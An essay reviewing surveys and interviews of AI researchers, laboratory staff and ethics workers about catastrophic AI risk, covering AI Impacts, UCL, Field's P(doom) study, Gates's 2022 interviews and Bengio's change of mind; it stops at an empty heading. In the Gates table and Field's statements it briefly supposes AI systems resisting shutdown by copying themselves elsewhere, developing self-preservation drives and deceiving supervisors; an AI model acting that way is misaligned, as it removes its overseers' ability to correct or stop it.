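AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier, to 2042, and the forecast for all occupations to 2098.

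The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. A fairly small change of opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share of people answering 10 or more passes one half. That share was between 41 and 51 per cent in 2023, depending on the question, and 51 per cent in 2024 across the three versions combined.

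NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10 per cent, unless developers introduce more safeguards. The report counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. An expert could expect a disaster of that size and still consider extinction almost impossible, so this figure does not confirm the 10 per cent found in the survey above.

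### Who replies

Low response rates are normal for large surveys of busy professionals, but they make the results hard to generalise. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about 760 people, or 4 per cent of everyone invited, put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. The other respondents gave lower figures, and nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have answered.

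The 2023 team sensibly kept the invitation vague, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to accept it, and checked whether respondents differed from the people who ignored it. They found no differences that would have changed the results much, but such a check cannot show what the people who never replied think.

Some critics have objected to the questions and to who paid for them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, who have supported campaigns about existential risk. Some researchers suspect that this funding influenced the framing of the questions. AI Impacts published its full questionnaire, so readers can at least judge the framing themselves.

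The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Slightly different wording, multiple-choice answers and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

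A forecasting survey described by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also attracted people worried about AI. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Most had some experience in AI, but generally no more than five years.

Recent polls are scarcer, which is a problem because the two largest surveys predate the break-ins of 2026. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half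 favoured slowing or stopping that development. The two figures can both be correct if the larger one includes people who wanted to stop altogether.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent preferred slower progress, so opinion may have moved towards caution. But the questions differed, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Almost half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

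### Researchers and the public

A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them instead of asking for probabilities. The team first published the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and discussed them again in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people in 92 countries who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey, but only 4.3 per cent of those invited completed surveys that were analysed.

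The researchers were much more positive about AI than members of the British public, who had answered some of the same questions for the Office for National Statistics in 2023. Nine per cent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

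The two groups agreed more about the harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the three most important. Tech Brew (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77, 65 and 59 per cent, respectively. Most of the researchers were not British, which makes the comparison inexact, but the team checked the British researchers separately and found no substantial differences.

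The survey's best-known result comes from an open question about what one thing most worried researchers about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use, at 11 per cent, and misuse, at 10 per cent. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, calls this result a clear corrective to media hype.

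The 3 per cent is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and still be most worried about disinformation, which is already happening. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 per cent, as they did advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, which is still a minority but four times the figure in the headlines. The true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

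O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Their own question avoids that problem, but it asks each researcher only for a single worry. A safety panel also needs to know how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and researchers who all name "misuse" may disagree completely about both.

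The UCL team also argue that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", and that researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. This resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, but the survey is a poor test of either idea because it did not measure how confident people were in their answers or how closely they worked with the most advanced models. The public were also the least enchanted by AI, although they are furthest from it.

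Differences between employers were small and inconsistent. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as Slovic's findings on toxicologists would suggest. But they were also more likely to worry about hype and jobs, and according to Karanam they were about as likely as university researchers to name existential risk. Working for a company might therefore affect attitudes to public criticism more than attitudes to any particular danger. The survey cannot show whether this is true of frontier laboratories, because it grouped their staff with everyone else in industry.

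O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which had a response rate of 8 per cent. The three researchers classed 41 per cent of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. A question about only risks or only benefits would miss this ambivalence. An ambivalent scientist could vote either way on a release.

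### A panel of forecasters

Most surveys question a new group of people each time, so nobody finds out whose judgement was good. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the debate between AI sceptics and concerned experts, has tried to fix this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions and checks their accuracy over time. A Bloomberg article translated by Insider.gr calls the panel the best attempt its journalists know of to forecast the effects of AI.

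In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panel members were also predicting what their colleagues would think, which is slightly different from predicting what AI will be able to do.

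The panel's spring 2026 question about catastrophe covered AI disasters that kill at least a tenth of the world's people. It excluded futures in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose power. AI Impacts counts those futures together with extinction, so its figures are not directly comparable with the panel's answers.

The panel's experts also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter at 30 per cent or lower. Scoring their forecasts can eventually show which experts judge short-term progress well. It will help less with forecasts of extinction, because there can be no series of past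 cases to learn from.

### Two clusters of belief

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to explain why experts disagree so much. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field contacted 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, a response rate of about 10 per cent.

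Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them were central to his explanation:

| Statement, shortened | All who agreed | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
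| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who thought of AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution. On this account, experts who disagree about a safety decision may be imagining different kinds of machine. A reviewer who thinks of the model as a tool will look for people who might misuse it, while one who thinks of it as an agent will also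 ask whether it behaved honestly during the tests.

The clusters are groups of correlated statements, which are weaker evidence of two camps than groups of people would be. The same statements would be correlated even if researchers were spread evenly along a line from one view to the other. Field's totals suggest considerable overlap. Since 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, assuming that everyone answered both questions. That position is consistent but doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

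The contrast with safety researchers also depends on very few people. They made up 9 per cent of respondents, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

### Does knowledge produce concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight and 33 per cent for the alignment problem.

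Field overstates the gap in his abstract, where he writes that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Researchers are also unfamiliar with many specialist terms in their own field. For example, 41 per cent had heard little or nothing about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

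People who knew the safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent believed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it, and he called the link strong. But the correlation he reports between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated is only −0.23, which means that familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

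Even this weak link could have other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary than people who think the subject is silly. Joining a community of safety researchers could also teach people its terms and attitudes. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster, which fits all of these explanations equally well.

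In a small experiment, Field asked respondents for their opinions before and after they read one of four randomly assigned short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

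If knowledge alone produced concern, the warnings should have had more effect than the news article. But the test was weak. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the test would probably have detected only a large difference. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from learning a subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute's debate gave people much more exposure to arguments about AI safety, yet the sceptics barely changed their estimates. Most of these sceptics were forecasters rather than AI researchers, but their scepticism did not depend on ignorance. Together with Field's experiment, this makes it more likely that much of the correlation comes from who chooses to read about AI safety, although reading may still persuade some people.

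It matters to a frontier laboratory whether knowledge of AI safety makes people concerned or concerned people seek out the knowledge. In the first case, a training course could make the laboratory's reviewers more cautious. In the second, a course would change little, and the laboratory would affect its decisions more by choosing whom to hire. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could test this by selecting among them by lottery and surveying all of them a year later.

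### Morale and silence in safety work

In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 100 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists on topics including personality and moral values. Most of the alignment researchers did not think their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. AE Studio recruited volunteers, largely through the two communities' online forums, so the results may not represent people who don't use those forums.

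Doubt about their field could lead safety researchers to argue for delay, resign, or stop arguing because it seems pointless. Surveyors can't learn which of these happens from a personality questionnaire unless they also follow what the respondents do at work. There also seems to be no published survey of whether junior staff at safety organisations keep quiet more often than senior staff. To measure this, researchers could ask people at each grade to describe their most recent serious concern and whom they told.

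In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns in internal meetings. The figure came from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency that benefits when journalists repeat a surprising statistic, whether or not it is accurate. The article's headline and summary don't say how many people were surveyed or how the agency found them. Without those facts, readers can't tell whether "AI workers" means engineers at frontier laboratories or anyone whose job involves a chatbot.

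The question was also much broader than the headline, covering any concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy" that respondents had kept to themselves because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82 per cent could therefore include an employee who once kept quiet about a wrong date in a sales demonstration. The reasons respondents gave are plausible (42 per cent feared an industry blacklist and 40 per cent feared losing shares), but they come from the same unknown sample.

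Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found that silence was common in other workplaces too, so even an accurate figure of 82 per cent would not show that AI companies have a special problem. The claim deserves no weight as an estimate for frontier laboratories. At most, it is a reason to run a proper survey with a known list of employees, a published response rate and a separate question about safety.

### Beliefs and decisions

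Surveys also show that a person's risk judgement is a poor guide to the decision they would make. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet only 35 per cent thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they could say so without agreeing to give up a bonus or postpone a launch.

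The UCL survey shows a similar pattern. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent), and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some may believe that a careful laboratory should build AGI first, and others may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk. A company that hired only people who took AGI seriously could therefore end up with staff who were both more worried about the risks and more eager to develop AI quickly.

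The people who make the largest safety decisions hardly appear in these samples. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Frontier laboratories have also been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits respondents, so its team thinks its latest survey probably under-represents their researchers. This could distort the results, because *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that academics were more sceptical than frontier laboratory researchers about explosive AI progress.

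Chief executives and the panels that advise them are so few that a random sample of 4,000 AI researchers would probably miss them all. If some did reply, their answers would barely affect the average, and anonymity would prevent anyone from matching those answers with the releases they approved.

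## Interviews, fieldwork and researchers' own accounts

Interviewers can ask researchers for the reasoning behind an opinion and see how they respond when someone challenges it. In a survey, a researcher who answers "5 per cent" can't explain the figure or dispute the question. However, interviews reach far fewer people than surveys, and the interviewers' own views may affect the answers.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

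In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Interviews*, the website that hosts the transcripts, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates chose the other five on recommendation. Gates (2022) explained in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* that the first email to the main group did not mention these risks, so people worried about them had no special reason to accept. Nine in ten interviewees were men, and their median age was about 30. The interviews therefore reveal more about the people companies might hire than about the people who run those companies.

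Gates asked interviewees what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that instrumental convergence will lead such systems to resist any attempt to switch them off. Interviewees accepted the first argument more readily, partly because they had seen current systems misinterpret their goals.

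The same objections came up repeatedly, and Gates often argued back:

| Researchers' objection | Gates's answer |
|---|---|
| Normal progress will solve the problem | It may not, given who is building these systems and what they want |
| Humans don't share all their values either | Most humans have less power than an advanced AI would, and they resemble each other more |
| People would see the danger and stop | People are bad at stopping something with so much money and power behind it |
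| Someone could physically switch the AI off | A system that reasons well might expect this and copy itself elsewhere |
| Humans would supervise it | It might out-think and deceive its supervisors |

In most of these objections, the researchers were predicting that their profession would test its systems, choose sensible goals and stop in time. A safety test of a model can't show whether that trust is justified, and NASA's engineers also worked in an organisation that tested and reviewed everything. Many interviewees also assumed that the government, the leading companies or someone else was already dealing with the problem.

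The interviewees' opinions were less settled than a survey would suggest. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some of this overlap may come from how the team classified the answers, since one person did most of the classifying and nobody systematically checked it.

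Five or six months later, 51 per cent of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. The interviews look far more effective than the short texts in Field's experiment, but Gates had no comparison group. The impressive new AI models that appeared in April and May 2022 may also have influenced beliefs, and people may tell a friendly interviewer what they think the interviewer hopes to hear. A lasting effect does not necessarily mean greater worry. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved.

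In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews with therapy, because the relationship between interviewer and researcher seemed to affect how open the researcher was, however strong the arguments were. Gates also thought that established researchers were harder to persuade than younger ones because their views of the world were more fully worked out. Field reports that machine-learning researchers preferred to read about the risks in technical material by other machine-learning researchers. If so, a review panel might give less weight to a warning from a policy specialist than to the same warning from an engineer.

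In the interviews, researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument than those who had not, and 30 people who had not heard the term accepted it. Unfamiliarity with AI alignment therefore explains little of the scepticism that Gates encountered.

### Disagreement among safety researchers

People who worry about AI also disagree about what the main danger is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews conducted with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them at least partly accepted that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven gave some credence to the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, but two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. A company that appoints a safety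 expert to its review panel could therefore get very different advice depending on whom it chooses.

McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Interviewees criticised it for relying too much on theory, being insular and lacking independent thought. Some thought it had helped to start a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and others objected to its campaign for a pause. Daniel Filan suggested that people expect the first generally intelligent system to resemble the latest success. Many people thought it would resemble DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo when that was the major breakthrough, and later thought it would resemble a language model.

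These criticisms are more credible because they come from inside the movement, but McLean picked interviewees partly for their seniority and partly because they were easy to find. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic group, but nobody from it was available to be interviewed. McLean also warned that not every subject came up in every interview, so if seven people expressed a view, the other ten did not necessarily disagree.

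### What laboratory staff say in private

Employees of frontier laboratories may be more candid if nobody can identify them. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described a study that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone's team spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee thought that their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their laboratory could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon.

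According to Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, many of these employees said nothing in public because they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found a different reason for silence in other workplaces, the fear of being seen as a troublemaker. An employee who keeps quiet to preserve influence over a more important decision will have the same reason to keep quiet when that decision comes.

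Edouard Harris, who also worked on the study, said staff compared their work to Russian roulette, in which a player survives one shot and pulls the trigger again. Vaughan described the same mistake at NASA. But Perrigo's article doesn't say how many of the 200 interviewees worked at laboratories or how many of those were worried, and people with complaints had the most reason to talk to Gladstone. The interviews show that some staff had serious concerns in 2024, but not whether those staff were typical.

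Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Despite this agreement, they were split over whether governments should set "red lines" that companies may not cross, though almost all wanted companies to be more open.

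The journalist Jasmine Sun has also spoken with laboratory researchers, often off the record for about an hour. In June 2026, she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she liked to ask them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and that almost all of them had no idea. She said most people she knew in the industry expected AI to eliminate a great many jobs within a few years, whatever they believed about the longer term.

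Sun found several reasons why people who expect such disruption keep building AI. Some are optimistic about its benefits, some think the technology will arrive whatever they do, and some want to make money before automation leaves everyone else in a "permanent underclass". Evidence of danger might change the optimists' minds, but people who think AI is inevitable could accept the same evidence and keep building it. In the earlier numerical example, the harm was 40 times the loss from delay, so a reviewer who thought delay would prevent less than a fortieth of that harm would vote for release even if disaster were certain.

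A smaller group did not care whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that AI take over. One influential person told Sun he worried more about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning humans. Sun did not think this view was common in the laboratories, but a person who holds it might agree with everyone else about what a model could do and still not count the result as harm.

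Sun also described how "doomer" has become a label in Silicon Valley for someone pessimistic and opposed to progress, and she thinks it discourages talented young people from working on safety. Technical safety research has partly escaped the stigma, thanks to prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. The label could therefore affect safety decisions by changing who works on safety, even if it doesn't change the views of people already on review panels.

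Sun's reporting is more recent than the other interviews and draws on sources closer to the laboratories. But some of the researchers were her friends or acquaintances, she gave no count of their answers, and nobody else can check her off-the-record conversations. Her account is most useful as a source of possible motives, which a confidential survey of staff could then measure.

### Responsibility without authority

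Ethics staff at large technology companies have tried to get their companies to act on ethical concerns, usually about fairness, privacy and accountability rather than catastrophic risks. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with such staff, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees said that engineers and product managers reacted well to them, but the staff's recommendations often led to no change.

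The main obstacle was the launch schedule. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff could not insist on changes. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the release. Sam (a pseudonym), an interviewee, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams felt pressure to get the product out. In these cases, goodwill towards ethics work did little to change decisions because schedules and rewards favoured the launch.

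Personal attitudes mattered more when there was no rule about whom to consult. Ethics staff looked for sympathetic teams, worked closely with them and sometimes gave up on the others. One staff member, Dave, tried to find out who had the most influence in a team before he presented his results. A product's review could therefore depend on who was building it. A formal requirement for early review would make these attitudes matter less.

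Staff also had to express ethics in numbers. When they recommended tools for measuring whether a model treated different groups fairly, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no good answer. James, an intern, bore the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers had before the *Challenger* launch. He had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its users down, but he never saw evidence that strong.

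*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with technologists, also finds that quantified and automated approaches to AI ethics gain authority more easily than arguments from people's experience. It builds on the work of Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied AI laboratories before her death in 1997. It recommends that technical work state plainly what its numbers cannot show. A system card could follow this advice by listing unmeasured harms beside the test scores.

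Some ethics staff avoided the problem by not using the word "ethics". Kate told teams she was there to help them make a better product, and found that everyone could support this goal. But this approach fails when the safer choice is to make the product less appealing or not to release it.

People who objected also took a personal risk. Staff evaluated for launches and revenue could harm their careers by delaying either. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day without any protection. When people like him leave, a company loses the staff most willing to object. Interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of these pressures, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

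Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because people with the worst stories may have been the most eager to talk or the least free to. The study also mostly describes one side of the relationship between fairness teams and their colleagues. One of the few interviewees outside these teams, a director called Siva, had never needed to consult the fairness team. He said that his company was well managed and that such problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

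The firms in the study had between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees, and most frontier laboratories were much smaller at the time. These laboratories have since given safety panels a formal role in release decisions, which Ali's interviewees did not have. But OpenAI's panel can only make recommendations, so its members may face some of the same difficulties.

### The culture of AI safety

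Safety researchers have a culture too, and it might make them overestimate danger. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the network of people who want to reduce existential risk from AI is an "epistemic community", with common values and ways of producing knowledge. Many people in the network share the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

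They examined four places where this community forms its views: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Money supports all four. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and the community kept growing after his company's bankruptcy ended the fund.

The paper begins with a hypothetical student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* (a book about the dangers of AI), follows online debates and then takes a job building language models. The story shows how opinions that look independent could have a common origin without anyone acting in bad faith. A company might consult a safety researcher, a career adviser and a published forecast, and all three might indicate that a model is dangerous. If their assumptions all came from the same forum, their agreement would be little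 more evidence than a single opinion.

Ahmed and colleagues say the AI safety community "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge. In a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Ahmed asked how AGI had changed from a niche thought experiment into something that policymakers and the media treat as inevitable. In 2026, part of the answer must be that AI models have improved so much. A community's funding can explain why an idea spread, but it can't show whether the idea is wrong.

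When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, the few comments were about how hard it was to read. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by an employee of the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), offers a defence from within the community. It argues for bringing more talented people into work on preventing global catastrophes. On this view, recruitment is a sensible response to a neglected problem. Other research fields also recruit students and award prizes, and having an epistemic culture did not make the Knorr Cetina study's physicists wrong about particles.

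Some of the community's money also pays for disagreement. In September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its own estimates about AI. But independent critics are hard to find. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded events run by FAR.AI, the organisation that published McLean's interviews about the movement's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

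The critics also have commitments. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. People who start from that view will probably look harder for the influence of money than for good technical arguments.

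### Tufekci's "wrong nightmares"

The dispute between these groups is partly about which harms deserve attention. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described an "identity-based conflict" emerging between people concerned about AI's existing harms and those concerned about future ones. The occasion was a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

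The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci used her NeurIPS keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", to criticise researchers for concentrating on AGI and neglecting immediate problems such as addiction to chatbots, Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. When an audience member objected that these problems were already well known, Tufekci replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

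Tufekci's description doesn't fit AI researchers in general, judging by the University College London survey, in which few named existential risk as their main worry. But it may fit the best-known researchers. According to Landymore's summary of his article in *The Atlantic*, Alex Reisner thought that many developers were working on tangible problems while prominent figures talked about imagined ones.

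The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to call loss of control imaginary, but Tufekci's point about attention still applies to safety decisions. Chatbot addiction would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so fear of the largest disasters could lead a careful panel to approve a product that harms many people in smaller ways.

### Bengio's change of mind

Reisner criticised prominent figures including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI and has described how he came to fear it. In May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied having said so and gave his own account of what happened.

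He began research in 1986 and for decades gave little thought to how people might misuse his results, because AI seemed far from human ability. In about 2019, he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument but had not "fully digested" what it meant emotionally for him and his career. He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would enjoy great benefits first. He was glad other people studied safety, and he continued his own work.

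When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the letter calling for a pause, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

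Bengio thinks the change was difficult partly because most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. The thought that their work may contribute to something terrible is painful, so people push it aside or find reassuring arguments. He also wrote about his love for his young grandchild and admitted that on some days he wished he could stop thinking about the danger.

Ego is a plausible reason for the delay, but Bengio's account also gives a simpler one, which is that he thought human-level AI was very distant in 2019 and had new evidence in 2023 that it might be close. Someone with no pride in his career could have changed his mind at the same time. His search for ChatGPT's failures is also ambiguous as evidence of bias, because good scientists look for counterexamples. It would suggest bias only if he had searched less hard for flaws in a result he liked. He did have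 a professional reason to notice these particular flaws, since he had spent years trying to give AI the deliberate reasoning that ChatGPT seemed to lack.

Hindsight may also have distorted his account. People who change their minds tend to remember their old beliefs as weaker or less honest than they seemed at the time. In 2019 he joined a public Facebook exchange about Russell's argument and asked a sceptical colleague to respond to it, which gives some support to his memory that he understood the argument. The exchange can't confirm what he felt, and a lack of feeling is unlikely to have been recorded at the time.

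Bengio's case is also unusual, because researchers who pushed the same thoughts aside and never changed their minds don't write essays about it, and neither do those who considered the danger calmly and found it small. His essay is good evidence that an eminent scientist can experience this conflict, but it doesn't show how common the conflict is or how often it delays a decision.

### Fermi, Szilard and caution

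Bengio also used an example from physics to explain why people who agree on a probability may act differently. In 1939, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were considering whether uranium could undergo a nuclear chain reaction, which would make atomic bombs possible. Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

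Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent. In Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it. Fermi was applying a rule for scientific claims, meant to keep scientists from announcing things that turn out to be false, while Szilard was applying a rule for decisions, meant to protect people from harm. A test report at an AI company has to serve both purposes. Its writers should avoid claiming a danger they can't demonstrate, but the executives who read it shouldn't treat "not demonstrated" as "safe".

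The physicists' example is an imperfect argument for precaution. Szilard wanted scientists to keep their results secret, but he also helped to persuade the American government to begin atomic research because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. His fear of the bomb therefore helped to create it, though Germany never came close to building one. Some people at AI companies similarly argue that careful developers should build powerful AI before careless ones do. The story also comes from Szilard, who was right about the chain reaction, while people have forgotten the many 10 per cent possibilities that came to nothing.

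### LeCun's technical objection

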